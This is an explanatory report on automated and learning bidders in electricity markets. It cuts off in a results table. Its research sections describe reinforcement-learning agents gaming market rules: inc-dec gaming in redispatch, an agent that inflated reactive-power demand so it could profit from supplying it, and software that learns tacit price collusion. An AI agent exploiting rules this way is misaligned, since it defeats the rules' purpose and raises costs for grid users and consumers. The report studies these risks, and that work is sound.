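# Human oversight of AI bidding in regulated electricity and energy markets

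## How do automated agents bid in a regulated electricity market?

In a wholesale electricity market, power plants, batteries and other suppliers sell electricity in bulk to retailers and large consumers. Sellers submit bids stating how much they will supply in a given period and at what price, and in many markets they can change those bids until minutes before delivery. Software now places many bids. An automated bidder is software that sets the price, quantity or timing of bids with little or no human intervention. It may follow fixed rules, calculate a plan from a price forecast, or use the results of past or simulated bids to learn which ones earn money.

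Each bid is the responsibility of an asset operator, the firm or person that runs the plant, battery or group of flexible devices. The system operator keeps supply and demand in balance and, in many markets, selects the bids. A market monitor examines bids and prices for signs of abuse, and a regulator enforces the rules. One body can hold two of these roles. In Australia's National Electricity Market (NEM), which serves the east and south of the country, the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) is the system operator, while the Australian Energy Regulator (AER) both monitors and enforces. The rules require the AER to report on significant prices, and its *Significant Electricity Prices April to June 2026* (2026) lists significant rebids (changes to a bid after its first submission and before delivery) for particular days, including 20 April in Queensland and 21 June in Tasmania. In the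 Netherlands, TenneT operates the transmission grid, exchanges match most short-term trades, and the Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM) and the country's financial regulator oversee the integrity of trading.

### The merit order and the clearing price

The system operator or exchange ranks offers from lowest to highest price, known as the merit order, and accepts them in turn until supply meets demand. Under uniform pricing, the last offer needed sets a single clearing price, which every accepted seller receives regardless of its own bid. The European Union kept uniform pricing in its 2024 market reform (Kurz and Stricker, 2026, *Functional Architecture of European Electricity Trading Markets*).

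Suppose a region has three plants and each offers its whole capacity at its running cost.

| | Capacity | Offer per MWh | Output when demand is 680 MW | Output when demand is 780 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind farm | 300 MW | $0 | 300 MW | 300 MW |
| Coal plant | 400 MW | $60 | 380 MW | 400 MW |
| Gas plant | 300 MW | $140 | 0 MW | 80 MW |
| Clearing price | | | $60 | $140 |

When demand rises by about 15%, the price more than doubles, and the wind farm and coal plant collect the higher price too. At 780 MW of demand, buyers pay $109,200 for the hour. If a 100 MW battery enters with an offer of $100, it displaces the gas plant, which lowers the price to $100 and the bill to $78,000.

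A small seller in such a market does best to offer at cost, because a higher offer risks the sale and gains nothing as long as some other plant sets the price. A seller with market power, which is the ability to profitably move the price away from the competitive level, can gain by offering above cost. The battery could offer at $139 and still sell its 80 MW. The coal plant's owner has a stronger incentive. At a demand of 680 MW, the owner could raise the offer on 50 MW from $60 to $300, so that the gas plant must supply the last 30 MW and the price rises to $140. The coal plant would sell 30 MW less, but it would earn $80 above running cost on each of the remaining 350 MWh, or $28,000 an hour, instead of nothing above cost.

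Sellers of other goods can try the same thing, but it is unusually easy in electricity markets. Supply must match demand at every moment, a tighter constraint than in natural gas, where the network tolerates some imbalance. Storage is limited, so buyers cannot draw on stocks while they wait for a better price. Birkeland and AlSkaif (2024) call same-day electricity trading "forced" because traders must place all the power that plants generate or pay a fee to have it balanced. Many households pay a fixed tariff, so their consumption barely falls when the wholesale price spikes. Some sellers are also what economists call pivotal, meaning that demand cannot be met without them. If demand in the example reaches 900 MW, the wind farm and the gas plant can supply only 600 MW between them, so the coal plant's owner can ask any price up to the market's legal cap. The AER's *Wholesale electricity market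 performance report 2026* (2026) found that competition had improved on average in 2025, but that large participants remained pivotal at some times and places, especially in Queensland and during evening peaks.

### Energy, reserve, balancing and capacity

Electricity markets trade several products separately because a price for energy alone would not pay for all the ways a megawatt can be useful. Energy is the electricity a plant delivers. Reserve is a promise to hold back some capacity and raise or lower output if the grid's frequency drifts. Australia buys reserve as frequency control ancillary services (FCAS), while European operators classify it by whether they activate it automatically or manually. European grid operators call on balancing energy close to real time, when actual supply and demand differ from what traders had agreed.

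Capacity is a longer commitment to be available in future periods of scarcity. Payments for it help cover the fixed costs of plants that run only a few hours a year. Britain's capacity auctions set a price per kilowatt per year, and batteries compete in them. ESS News' *UK floats capacity market rule changes for BESS and other technologies* reported a proposal for a separate first round for new plants that can run indefinitely, with a price cap likely above £75 per kilowatt per year.

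Because of this split, a battery operator has to choose every few minutes how to use the battery. Energy discharged now is unavailable in the evening, and capacity held for reserve cannot serve the energy market at the same time.

### One battery through a trading day

Suppose a battery in New South Wales can discharge 100 MW for two hours, or 200 MWh in total. The prices and quantities below are illustrative, but the procedure is the NEM's.

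A battery operator's software forecasts the next day's prices from weather, expected demand and plant outages. Suppose it expects $20 per MWh at midday, when solar output is high, and $140 in the early evening. If the battery returns 85% of the energy it buys and loses the rest as heat, the operator must buy about 235 MWh to sell 200 MWh, at a cost of $4,700 against revenue of $28,000. Leaving wear aside, charging is profitable whenever the buying price is below 0.85 times the selling price. Because a battery burns no fuel, the larger cost of selling now is the price the same energy could fetch later. Selling at $140 at 6 pm forgoes $160 per MWh if the price reaches $300 at 7 pm.

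By 12.30 pm on the day before delivery, the operator sends AEMO an initial offer with ten price bands. For each five-minute interval, the operator specifies how many megawatts it places in each band. The prices become final at 12.30 pm, but the operator can shift megawatts between bands until dispatch. The rules require the operator to submit each shift, called a rebid, as soon as practicable after learning of the change in conditions that prompted it, and to attach a brief, verifiable reason.

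Suppose the operator has placed all 100 MW in a $100 band from 6 pm onwards. At 5.40 pm a coal unit fails, and the forecast for 7 pm rises to $900. The software moves the megawatts for 6 pm into a $5,000 band, which in effect keeps the energy in the battery, and leaves those for 7 pm at $100. Twenty minutes later, it may reverse the change in response to a new forecast. From outside, the $5,000 offer looks much like the coal owner's trick in the earlier example, but the operator may be saving the battery's two hours of energy for when the grid needs them most. AER notes that conduct which resembles an exercise of market power may be an efficient response to changing conditions or a plant's technical limits.

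Every five minutes, AEMO's dispatch system finds the cheapest combination of offers that meets demand within the network's limits, then sends the battery a target. The battery delivers the energy, and AEMO pays for it at that interval's price. Delivering 100 MW for five minutes supplies 8.3 MWh, worth about $1,167 at $140/MWh. Five-minute settlement began in October 2021 and strengthened the incentive to fine-tune bids close to real time.

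A European battery operator follows a different sequence, starting with a day-ahead auction in which each sale is a commitment. Suppose it sells 100 MWh for the hour from 7 pm at €90 per MWh. Traders then deal continuously in the intraday market, on a first-come, first-served basis. That afternoon, the 7 pm hour trades there at €60 and the hour from 9 pm at €110. The software buys back the 7 pm position and sells the stored energy for 9 pm instead, which raises net revenue from €9,000 to €14,000. Near delivery, the grid operator activates balancing energy. Afterwards, anyone whose physical delivery differs from their final position settles the difference as an imbalance cost.

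### How much of the bidding is automated

The best figures come from Australia, where the AER counted 6.8 million offers in 2020 and 79 million in 2025. Initial offers roughly quadrupled, while rebids rose from 5.4 million to 73 million. Batteries accounted for most of the increase in rebids, going from 2.6 million to 49 million. New plants explain only a small part of the growth, since the number of registered generating units rose from 295 to 420 while annual bids per unit rose from about 23,000 to 189,000. Most of the bids are for frequency services (68 million in 2025, against 12 million for energy). The consultancy Modo Energy (2025) found a similar trend for energy alone, with 5,000 bids a day in 2021 and 30,000 in 2025. It also found that batteries that rebid more often did not capture more revenue, and that revenue depended on forecast accuracy instead.

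These are counts of rebid messages, which human traders can also send. *Automated bidding and utilisation of third-party services*, an AER bulletin of 5 August 2026 on what the regulator expects of firms that use such software, states that auto-bidding "now represents the vast majority of rebids made by renewable and battery resources". The AER gives no percentage, and the statement does not cover coal or gas plants. *Bidding algorithms*, a 2025 post in the industry newsletter *Currently Speaking*, says that every large battery in the NEM uses some form of bidding platform, because without one its owner would need a large team of traders or would lose to competitors.

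The main evidence for Europe is ACM's *Algorithmic Trading in Wholesale Energy Markets* (2024), an exploratory study of trading in electricity and gas for delivery within 48 hours. ACM interviewed twelve traders, trading platforms and other parties, and surveyed a larger group of traders, about 20% of whom replied. It found that algorithms are widely used in short-term electricity trading and somewhat less so in gas. One reason is that a Dutch trader faces 168 electricity products for each delivery day (24 hourly, 48 half-hourly and 96 quarter-hourly), and the right position in each changes with every new wind or solar forecast. One trading platform told ACM that firms without physical assets made up about half of the volume in the intraday electricity market.

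The survey received too few replies to estimate a market share, as ACM acknowledges, and ACM did not analyse trading data or inspect the algorithms. There is clearer evidence that the use of algorithms is growing than of how common it is. In December 2025, after checking company documents, ACM again reported this growth in *energy traders reduce risks of algorithmic trading, but additional improvements are needed*.

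### Rules, optimisation and learning

Adoption figures combine software that works in very different ways. The simplest automated bidders follow fixed rules, such as offering a set quantity whenever the market price passes a set level. A person chooses the rule and its numbers. According to ACM's *use of algorithmic trading on the energy market has increased strongly*, the summary that accompanied the Dutch study, most trading algorithms in that market were still of this type in 2024. Some also update the numbers themselves, while the structure of the rule stays as the programmer wrote it.

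An optimising bidder starts from a price forecast and computes the schedule that would earn the most within stated limits. This is the established approach for large batteries. Fluence, which supplies batteries and a bidding system called Mosaic, described the system in a submission to the Australian government (Fluence, 2026). Mosaic uses machine learning to forecast prices, and an optimiser then plans the battery's use within market rules, the plant's physical limits and the customer's strategy. The system can rebid every five minutes for all remaining intervals. Human traders choose the price bands and can override the result. Fluence says Mosaic supports 11 GW of wind, solar and battery capacity in Australia. Its assurances deserve some caution because it sells the software and wrote to oppose new rules for it, but its account of the method is specific.

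Mosaic uses machine learning in its forecasts, but it is not a learning bidder because its strategy comes from the optimiser and the people who configure it. Their goals matter a good deal. AER compared seven large batteries in New South Wales in 2025. When supply was tightest, the two whose owners had no other plants offered 60% of their capacity below the clearing price, while the five that belonged to larger portfolios offered 35%. The gap may exist because an owner with other plants gains on all of them when the price is high, but seven batteries are a small sample.

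A learning bidder develops its own strategy from results. Researchers usually use reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, receives a numerical reward such as trading profit, and learns to favour the actions that earned more. Because nobody has to specify the strategy in advance, the software may arrive at bids that exploit the wording of a market rule. Ganesh and Bunn (2024), in *Algorithmic Trading of Real-time Electricity with Machine Learning*, built such agents for a gas generator, a battery and a trader with no physical plant, and tested them in an experimental setting. At the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, Flaschel, Miskiw and colleagues combined a reinforcement-learning agent for day-ahead trades with optimisation. In a related study, Miskiw, Ludwig and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with two conventional methods for bidding a battery into several markets,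 and reported that anticipating later intraday profits remained difficult.

Commercial use is harder to establish. Some respondents to ACM's survey used or were developing machine learning, mainly to generate signals for traders, but in electricity also for algorithms that decide whether to place an order. The survey did not separate products in use from those in development, and software trained on historical data does not necessarily use reinforcement learning. Traders at the German utility RWE told its magazine en-former that they design their algorithms so that they can trace every step, which machine learning permits only to a limited extent. Fluence calls reinforcement learning impractical for batteries, arguing that it cannot reliably enforce physical limits such as warranty conditions. Learning algorithms probably already bid in some European electricity markets, but the published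 figures do not show how many do or how they behave.

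## How does a learning bidder find a strategy that exploits the rules?

Reinforcement learning describes a bidder in four terms. The state is what the software can observe before it bids, such as the hour, recent prices and the wind forecast. The action is the bid, usually a price and a quantity. The reward, usually profit, comes after the market has cleared. The policy is the rule that turns a state into an action, and training adjusts the policy to increase the reward.

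Zobernig, Fanta and colleagues (2025) built a simulated bidder of this kind at the AIT Austrian Institute of Technology and Delft University of Technology for their paper *Exploring Market Designs for Enhanced Flexibility Procurement with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Its inputs include the plant's available and running capacity, clearing prices from the last three days and the day's weather forecast. It bids a price and a volume for each hour. To calculate its reward, they multiply the amount sold in each hour by the difference between the clearing price and the plant's marginal cost (the cost of producing one more MWh), then add up the results.

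The market exists so that a system operator can buy changes in plant output to keep power lines from overloading, but that formula rewards the software only for the resulting profit. If a plant earns €20 by relieving an overloaded line, the reward is 20, whether or not the plant first helped to overload it.

### Learning by trial and error

The simplest learning bidder has a short list of possible bids and keeps an estimate, Q, of what each one earns. After every trial it updates the estimate for the bid it has just made:

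Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Here r is the reward from the latest trial and α is a step size between 0 and 1. With α at 0.1, the estimate moves a tenth of the way towards the latest result. After many trials of the same bid, Q settles near that bid's average reward. The software mostly submits the bid with the highest Q, but sometimes picks another at random, because it cannot learn the value of a bid it never makes. This is called exploration.

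Bidding for batteries and other plants that trade in several markets requires a longer formula, because a bid now can change what is possible later. *Exploring market power using deep reinforcement learning for intelligent bidding strategies* (Kell, Forshaw and McGough, 2020) sets out the standard version, Q-learning. It keeps a separate estimate for each combination of state and action, and replaces r with r + γ max Q(s′, a′). Here max Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action in the next state, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

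A table of estimates becomes unmanageable when a bid can take any price and volume, so deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with neural networks. Most of the studies below use a type in which one network (the critic) estimates Q and another (the actor) produces the bid. Training shifts the actor towards bids for which the critic estimates a higher Q, and random noise added to the bids makes the bidder explore.

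### A sale that the plant expects to cancel

Most European countries trade day-ahead electricity in large zones, each with a single price, and the auction ignores the power lines inside a zone. If the accepted offers would overload one of those lines, the system operator orders or buys changes in plant output to relieve it, which is called redispatch. Plants on the side with too much power reduce their output, and plants on the other side increase theirs. A plant that reduces output keeps the money from its day-ahead sale and saves fuel. Where redispatch is a market, the plant therefore pays the system operator to take over the delivery, in effect buying back the energy it sold.

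Suppose a gas plant is on the side of the line with too much power. It costs €60 per MWh to run, the zonal price is €50, and the plant can buy energy back in redispatch at €30. If the owner offers at cost, the plant sells nothing and earns nothing. If the owner offers at €49, the plant sells at €50. Whether it then makes or loses money depends on whether the line is congested.

| Day-ahead offer | Profit per MWh if the operator redispatches the plant | Profit per MWh if it does not |
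|---|---|---|
| €60 | €0 | €0 |
| €49 | €50 − €30 = €20 | €50 − €60 = −€10 |

If p is the chance of redispatch, the lower offer earns 20p − 10(1 − p) on average, or 30p − 10. It is profitable whenever p is above one third. Economists call this inc-dec gaming, short for "increase-decrease", because the plant increases its scheduled output in one market to decrease it at a profit in another. Gaming means earning money from the way a market rule is written while defeating the rule's purpose, whether or not the conduct is unlawful.

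Software that has no information about power lines can face the same choice. It has two possible bids, €60 and €49, both with an initial estimate of 0. The step size is 0.1, and the operator redispatches the plant on half of all days. The first time the software bids €49, the line is full, the reward is €20, and Q, the estimate for that bid, rises to 2. The second trial loses €10 and Q falls to 0.8. The third succeeds and raises Q to 2.7, and the fourth fails and lowers it to 1.4. Over many trials, Q settles around the true average of 5, while the estimate for the honest €60 bid stays at 0. The software then bids €49 nearly every day because that bid has the higher estimate, although it has no representation of congestion or the market rules.

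Early luck can affect which bid the software settles on. If the first trial had lost €10, Q would have fallen to −1, and software that always chose the higher estimate would have gone back to the honest bid permanently. With exploration, the software would sometimes try the €49 bid again. The result also depends on location. If redispatch came on only one day in five, the €49 bid would lose €4 on average, and the same software would learn to offer at cost.

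Adding a state, such as whether the day is windy, makes the strategy more selective. Suppose the operator redispatches the plant on 80% of windy days and 10% of calm ones. On average, the low bid then earns €14 on windy days and loses €7 on calm ones. Software that keeps separate estimates for the two kinds of day learns to offer at €49 when it is windy and €60 when it is calm, as an experienced trader might.

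If the gas plant's sale displaces a plant on the other side of the line that costs €50 per MWh to run, the system operator must pay that plant €50 to turn back up but collects only €30 from the gas plant. Grid users pay the €20 difference, which is the gas plant's profit. For 100 MW, this comes to €2,000 an hour, even though the same plants run as would have run if the gas plant had never bid.

### Why a small plant can do this

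The coal owner who raised prices by withholding output had to be large enough to move the market, but the gas plant does not. Hirth and Schlecht (2020) showed this in *Market-Based Redispatch in Zonal Electricity Markets*, using a game-theoretic model in which no seller can influence a price. Their result contradicts defenders of redispatch markets, who had argued that a plant in this position would need market power.

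The argument rests on two prices for the same energy. The zonal auction pays €50 everywhere, but redispatch prices vary by location, and energy is worth only €30 on the side with too much power. There may be many competing plants behind the line, with the running cost of one of them setting the €30 price. The gas plant takes both prices as given, and even with a single megawatt it can buy at the lower price and sell at the higher one.

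Plants on the short side of the line have the opposite incentive. Suppose one of them costs €40 per MWh to run and its owner expects redispatch to pay €80. Selling day-ahead at €50 would earn €10 per MWh. If the owner offers at €80 instead, the plant is not selected in the day-ahead auction, and the system operator later pays €80 to switch it on, for a profit of €40. The day-ahead market replaces the plant's power with more from the other side of the line, which makes the overload worse.

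Hirth and Schlecht solved the model for its Nash equilibrium, a set of bids in which no seller can gain by changing only its own. In that equilibrium, congestion grows, producers collect windfall profits, financial contracts tied to the zonal price become distorted, and investors have a reason to build plants in the wrong places. Holmberg (2024), in *The inc-dec game and how to mitigate it*, calls the problem regulatory arbitrage and says it also raises the risk of power outages. The Council of European Energy Regulators (CEER), in its *Paper on redispatching* (2024), expects that "rational agents will eventually exploit" openings for such arbitrage.

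The argument depends on two conditions. First, redispatch must pay a market price. Under the older arrangement, in which plants must take part and the system operator settles only their costs, the gas plant would lose €10 whether or not the operator redispatched it, since a redispatched plant would hand over the €60 it saved. Second, sellers must be able to predict congestion well enough, which in the example means expecting it with a probability above one third. Economists still disagree about how often this holds and how large the damage would be.

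### When the software misses the exploit

Finding the best strategy is often harder than in the two-bid example. In *Model design for the analysis of market-based redispatch*, Zobernig, Tolstrup and colleagues trained simulated gas and wind plants in a day-ahead market followed by redispatch, and compared them with simple bidders that always offered their full capacity at cost. The learning bidders did not always find the best strategy and sometimes earned less than the simple ones.

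They explain why with the example of a plant that can profit only if its own sales help to cause the overload. If the gas plant faces the same prices as before but the line still has room for 80 MW, each megawatt up to that limit is generated at a loss of €10, and each one beyond it earns €20 through the buyback. Selling 40 MW loses €400 an hour and selling 80 MW loses €800. The plant breaks even at 120 MW, and at 300 MW it earns €3,600. A bidder that starts with small sales and adjusts them step by step loses more as it sells more, so training pushes it back towards selling nothing.

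To get around this, the researchers split the bid into two decisions, one for each market, and trained the software on each market separately while still rewarding it for total profit. They note that this required no added assumption about the plant's strategy, but it did require people who understood why the software was stuck.

### What simulated bidders have learned

A learning bidder can profit by creating the problem it is paid to solve. *Approximating Energy Market Clearing and Bidding With Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wolgast and Nieße, 2023) describes an earlier experiment in a market for reactive power. Reactive power flows back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work, and system operators need it to keep voltage within limits. The agent controlled some electricity consumption and could also sell reactive power. It learned to use the consumption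 to raise the grid's need for reactive power, then earned money by meeting that need. Its only objective was profit, and the harm to the grid was a side effect.

The most precise test of whether a learning bidder finds inc-dec gaming is a 2025 study from AIT and Delft. Zobernig and colleagues placed one learning bidder in a day-ahead and redispatch market on a six-node network. An earlier study had calculated the most profitable bids for this market by conventional optimisation, so the team could compare the bidder's results with a known answer. Restricted to the same choices as the optimisation model, the bidder arrived at the same strategy and earned 99.8% of the profit the model had calculated, most of it from inc-dec gaming. Training took about 2,000 market sessions, the first 300 with random bids.

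The same bidder then faced four markets in sequence: balancing capacity, day-ahead energy, redispatch and balancing energy. Market conditions varied with Austrian demand, price and weather data from November 2022 to October 2023. Ordinary training produced compromise bids that suited no market particularly well. The bidder earned considerably more when the researchers trained it in stages, first on balancing, then on redispatch and finally on all four markets together. It earned more in the redispatch stage than in the balancing stage because it had local market power in redispatch and could game the two prices. In the final stage, it switched to balancing in some situations where wind and demand made inc-dec gaming less profitable.

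That success is partly due to how the researchers designed the training. The software had no concept of gaming, but the researchers knew that redispatch offered an opportunity for it and gave redispatch its own training stage. They also had no independent answer to compare with in the four-market case, so they measured the improvement only against the same bidder without staged training.

In another variant, the system operator could use reserved capacity for redispatch as well as balancing. The bidder then had more ways to earn money, but its profit fell slightly. The researchers found that it became more cautious because the link between a bid and its outcome was harder to trace and the remaining opportunities were more volatile. More complicated markets may therefore make some exploits harder to find for software that learns by trial and error, although a single bidder on a six-node network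 is weak evidence for a general rule.

Hirth and Schlecht's competitive plants, unlike a lone bidder, can be affected by others using the same strategy. Zobernig, Cremer and colleagues (2026), in *Strategisches Dilemma in lokalen Redispatch Märkten* ("strategic dilemma in local redispatch markets"), place two learning bidders on the exporting side of a single line, with all demand on the other side. Each one gains by selling more in the day-ahead market than the line can carry. But if their combined sales reach total demand, the day-ahead price falls to their own costs and the profit disappears, so each bidder benefits if the other sells less.

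The researchers assumed 10 MW of exploitable volume at a margin of €30 per MWh and tested four levels of outside uncertainty, from 0% to 90%. At every level, the two bidders reached more than 90% of the quantity that perfect coordination would have chosen and split the profit almost evenly. Above 50% uncertainty, they bid more aggressively, the price collapsed more often and profits varied more widely. The researchers conclude that uncertainty and the lack of coordination noticeably reduce the returns to gaming, and that a redispatch market with suitable limits could be efficient. They were asking whether gaming would attract investment in new plants over the long term. For the owner of an existing plant, the software still found most of the available profit.

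A learning bidder does not always find an exploit. Wolgast and Nieße trained between 10 and 40 bidders at once in a simulated grid of 372 nodes, where each seller received the price it bid. There was no second market in which to reverse a sale, and the bidders could not hold back capacity. They learned to undercut one another until they bid slightly above cost, roughly as economists would expect. So the same kind of algorithm that finds inc-dec gaming in one market design can learn fairly competitive bids in another.

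That study's main purpose was to make training faster. Clearing a market with network limits normally requires an optimal power flow, a calculation that finds the cheapest output within line and voltage limits. Wolgast and Nieße trained a neural network to predict the result and had the bidders learn from its predictions. Training time fell from 73.5 hours to 7.5 for 10 bidders, and from 144 hours to 35 for 40 bidders. The predictions were poor, with average errors in total cost of between 27% and 46%, and larger errors were associated with worse bids. The researchers warn that bidders can exploit mistakes in the model. A firm that trains software this way could end up with a strategy that works in the model but not in the real market.

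In an older example, a 2020 simulation by Kell and colleagues, the bidders used market power instead of a gap between two markets. The simulation represented the British market of 2018 with 60 companies and 1,085 power plants. One company, or a group acting as one, learned its bids while everyone else offered at cost. Average prices stayed between £70 and £100 per MWh until the strategic bidder held about 35% of capacity, then rose to between £170 and £220. The largest group mostly bid either £600, the maximum allowed, to push up the price, or £0 to guarantee a sale. When the researchers lowered the maximum to £150, prices stayed at around £60 to £80 whatever the bidder's size.

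The sharp price rise above 35% of capacity describes a perfectly coordinated group, because the first bidder to cross that threshold combined EDF, RWE and SSE under one strategy. EDF Energy, the largest single company, had less than half that capacity. The bidder's reward was the average market price in each period. Kell and colleagues considered this a close match for profit, but it leaves out how much the bidder sold and at what cost. They also report that prices begin to climb when a strategic bidder holds about 11% of capacity, although the same paper describes prices as stable up to 35%.

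### How far simulations can be trusted

All of these results come from software trained in artificial markets, and one difference from real trading is how much practice the software gets. Renshaw-Whitman, Zobernig and colleagues (2024), in *Non-stationarity in multiagent reinforcement learning in electricity market simulation*, trained their bidders on 100,000 market clearings, which would take more than 11 years at one clearing an hour. The staged training in the four-market study covered 6,720 simulated days, or about 18 years. Australia's five-minute market would produce 100,000 results in just under a year, but mistakes would still cost real money. With the gas plant's numbers, every failed €49 bid on 100 MW loses €1,000 an hour.

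A firm would probably train its software on a simulator or on past data first, which avoids the losses from experimenting in the real market. But past prices do not show how the grid would have responded to bids that nobody made, and software trained on a simulator can discover only the exploits that the simulator contains. A trader who already knows about inc-dec gaming could shorten the search by adding the right bid to those the software tries.

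The simulated grids are also small. Pozzi, Papadaskalopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Demand Flexibility in Addressing Inc-Dec Gaming in Redispatch Markets*, reviewed earlier models of the strategy. Most used optimisation or algebra instead of learning. None that specified a network had more than 24 nodes, and all covered a single trading period. Congestion is easier to predict on a small grid than on a national one, which probably raises the chance of redispatch above the level at which gaming is profitable. Kell and colleagues modelled a whole country but left out its power lines, so inc-dec gaming could not arise.

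Training several bidders together creates a further problem. Renshaw-Whitman and colleagues studied simple markets, mostly with two firms that each had a cost of $40 per MWh. When each firm learned independently, its software treated the rival's bids as part of the environment. As the rival changed its strategy, the profit from any given bid changed too, and earlier estimates went out of date. The software could reach a point where Q matched the profit it received, so r − Q was zero and learning stopped, even though a different bid would have earned more.

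Such a result can look like a settled strategy when it is a failure to learn. Renshaw-Whitman and colleagues therefore measured how much more profit each firm could have made, given what its rival was doing. They found that the problem disappeared when each firm's critic could see every firm's bids during training, which real competitors would not normally allow. The studies with only one learning bidder avoid this difficulty, as does any comparison with a known best answer, so the 99.8% result deserves more confidence than most.

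The choice of markets limits what even that result can prove. In slides on an early version of the redispatch model, Zobernig (2023) stated that the objective was for agents to learn to increase their rewards through the opportunities between the two markets, and gave inc-dec gaming as the example. Economists had described this strategy long before anyone trained software to find it. These experiments show that reinforcement learning can find a profitable gap when one is present, but they provide little evidence about how many undiscovered gaps real market rules contain, or how often software would find one that people had missed. The reactive-power experiment comes closer to discovery, but there too the researchers had given the agent control over both the demand and the supply.

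### Evidence from real markets

Pozzi and colleagues cite empirical evidence of inc-dec gaming in Britain, Italy and Germany, and say that it played a crucial role in American markets' move to prices that differ by location. Hertie School's *Study EU proposal on overloaded power lines would invite gaming*, a summary of Hirth and Schlecht's work, says that earlier episodes usually ended in a change of market design or intervention by regulators. The sums at stake can be large. Germany, Poland and Spain each redispatched about 5% of their electricity demand in 2023, at a cost of £2 billion in Germany alone. Much of this reflects the growth of wind and solar power, though, and nobody has established how much is due to gaming.

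None of those accounts attributes the conduct to learning software, and there appears to be no public record of a deployed learning bidder discovering any exploit in an electricity market, including inc-dec gaming. This is weak evidence that it has not happened, because firms rarely disclose how their bidding software works. A sale at €49 followed by a buyback at €30 looks the same in the market's data whether a trader, an optimiser or a learning bidder chose it, so a market monitor would need the firm's own records to tell which one did.

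## Can learning bidders raise prices together without an agreement?

Unlike inc-dec gaming, which a plant can profit from alone, tacit collusion takes at least two sellers, who keep prices above the competitive level by responding to each other without an agreement. Each seller could earn more today by undercutting the others, but holds back because the others would cut their prices in return. Much of the recent research on whether software can collude this way builds on *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), in which Calvano and colleagues reported that simulated pricing algorithms learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating.

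### A game with two sellers

Suppose plants A and B can each supply 100 MW at a running cost of $40 per MWh, and demand is 100 MW every hour. Each owner can offer at $80 or $100 per MWh. The plant with the lower offer sells all 100 MW, and its offer sets the price. If the offers are equal, each plant sells 50 MW. The table gives each owner's hourly profit.

| | B offers $100 | B offers $80 |
|---|---|---|
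| A offers $100 | A $3,000, B $3,000 | A $0, B $4,000 |
| A offers $80 | A $4,000, B $0 | A $2,000, B $2,000 |

If the owners meet only once, $80 is the better offer whatever the other does, so both choose it and earn $2,000. Now suppose they meet every hour, and each offers $100 until the other undercuts, then $80 for good. Undercutting earns A an extra $1,000 in the first hour and costs $1,000 in every later hour. With γ again as the discount factor, the future loss is worth

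1,000γ + 1,000γ² + 1,000γ³ + … = 1,000γ / (1 − γ)

This is at least as large as the $1,000 gain when γ is 1/2 or more. In general, the high price can last when γ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P), where T is the profit from undercutting, R is the profit when both offer high, and P is the profit when both offer low.

Retaliation can also work if both owners return to $100 after two hours, but the condition becomes γ + γ² ≥ 1, so γ must be at least about 0.62. One hour is never enough, because a $1,000 loss an hour from now counts for less than $1,000 now. More sellers make collusion harder. With four identical plants sharing the same demand, permanent retaliation works only if γ is at least 0.83, and with ten, γ must be at least 0.94.

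An owner values money an hour from now almost as much as money now, so the discount factor γ rarely stops people from keeping prices high together. They also have to notice undercutting, tell it apart from a change in demand, and expect a response to it. For a learning bidder, the programmer sets γ.

### How software could get there

Suppose a learning bidder runs each plant, with γ set at 0.9 and the previous hour's pair of bids as its state. At first $80 usually looks better. But if each bidder picks at random in one hour out of ten, both will randomly choose $100 about once in 400 hours, or 250 times in 100,000 rounds of training. Each then earns $3,000 instead of the usual $2,000, and its estimate for the higher bid rises.

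If A's software later undercuts, B's software earns nothing at $100. It lowers its estimate for bidding $100 after an undercut and switches to $80. A's software now earns $2,000 an hour. Over many such episodes, A's estimate for undercutting approaches $4,000 + 0.9 × $20,000 = $22,000, compared with $30,000 for staying at $100. Both bidders may then keep offering $100, having learned to retaliate without being programmed to. They could also settle at $80. The outcome depends on how much they explore and the order of events.

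*Learning to Charge More* (2025), a theoretical study of Q-learning firms, distinguishes permanent retaliation, which is an equilibrium when γ is high enough, from what it calls naive collusion. In naive collusion, firms keep charging the high price regardless of what the others do. This is normally not an equilibrium, because a firm could gain by undercutting the others and they would not respond. The firms keep their prices high because they have not learned that a lower price would be more profitable.

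A high price may also arise without cooperation. If demand in the example is 160 MW and B offers $80, A can offer $100 and still sell the 60 MW left after B sells its full 100 MW. A earns $3,600 this way, but only $3,200 by matching B's offer and selling 80 MW. This is one-sided market power, which A would use even if B never reacted.

Sellers who share a bidding vendor can look coordinated too. When the vendor's forecast for 7 pm rises, every client's bid may rise with it, even if each bid is the best one for that client alone. The problem is more serious if the software also considers how one client's bid affects another client's profit, because the vendor then connects the sellers without any of them having to threaten retaliation.

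Researchers cannot distinguish these cases from prices alone, but in a simulation they can force one bidder to undercut the others and watch how they respond. If the bidders are colluding, the others should cut their bids for long enough to make undercutting unprofitable, then return to the old price.

### Four generators on a seven-node grid

Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, ran this test at the Technical University of Denmark. Four simulated generators with capacities between 35 and 42 MW sell into a grid of seven nodes, where total demand is fixed at 66, 85 or 96 MW. Each node has its own price, capped at €4,000 per MWh. In the simplest version, every generator costs €20 per MWh to run. In the others, two generators still cost €20, and the other two cost either €30 and €10 or €40 and €1. The researchers adapted the grid from an earlier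 study that had designed it to allow strong collusion, which makes collusion easier to find.

Each generator uses TD3, an actor-critic algorithm of the kind described in the previous section. Its offer starts at its true running cost and rises over 12 blocks of output, and the software sets only how steeply it rises. After each round, the software receives the generator's own output and profit and the price at every node. It calculates the next bid from a limited history of this data and of its own bids. When bidding, it has no access to rivals' bids or profits and no information about the grid or the market rules. During training, though, the critics could use information from all four generators.

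Training lasted 100,000 rounds with γ at 0.99, starting with 4,000 rounds of random bids. The researchers phased out exploration over 90,000 rounds and measured behaviour in the last 10,000. They repeated this in 18 markets, which combined three levels of demand, three sets of costs, and a grid with or without line limits. Without line limits, prices were generally only modestly higher than if everyone had bid at cost. Line limits raised prices much further, especially when demand was high and costs were similar.

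From the 18 markets, the researchers chose three with line limits for closer testing. Behaviour in these was fairly stable, the bids were not simply at the maximum, and a generator could have earned more immediately by changing its bid. The first test was the forced undercut. In the second, the researchers retrained the bidders with a very short memory and a very low γ, which should make retaliation impossible to sustain. In the third, the generators took turns switching to whichever bid earned the most immediately. If they had been colluding, the first to switch would have gained, then ended up worse off as the others followed.

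| | Low demand, large cost differences | Low demand, medium cost differences | Medium demand, large cost differences |
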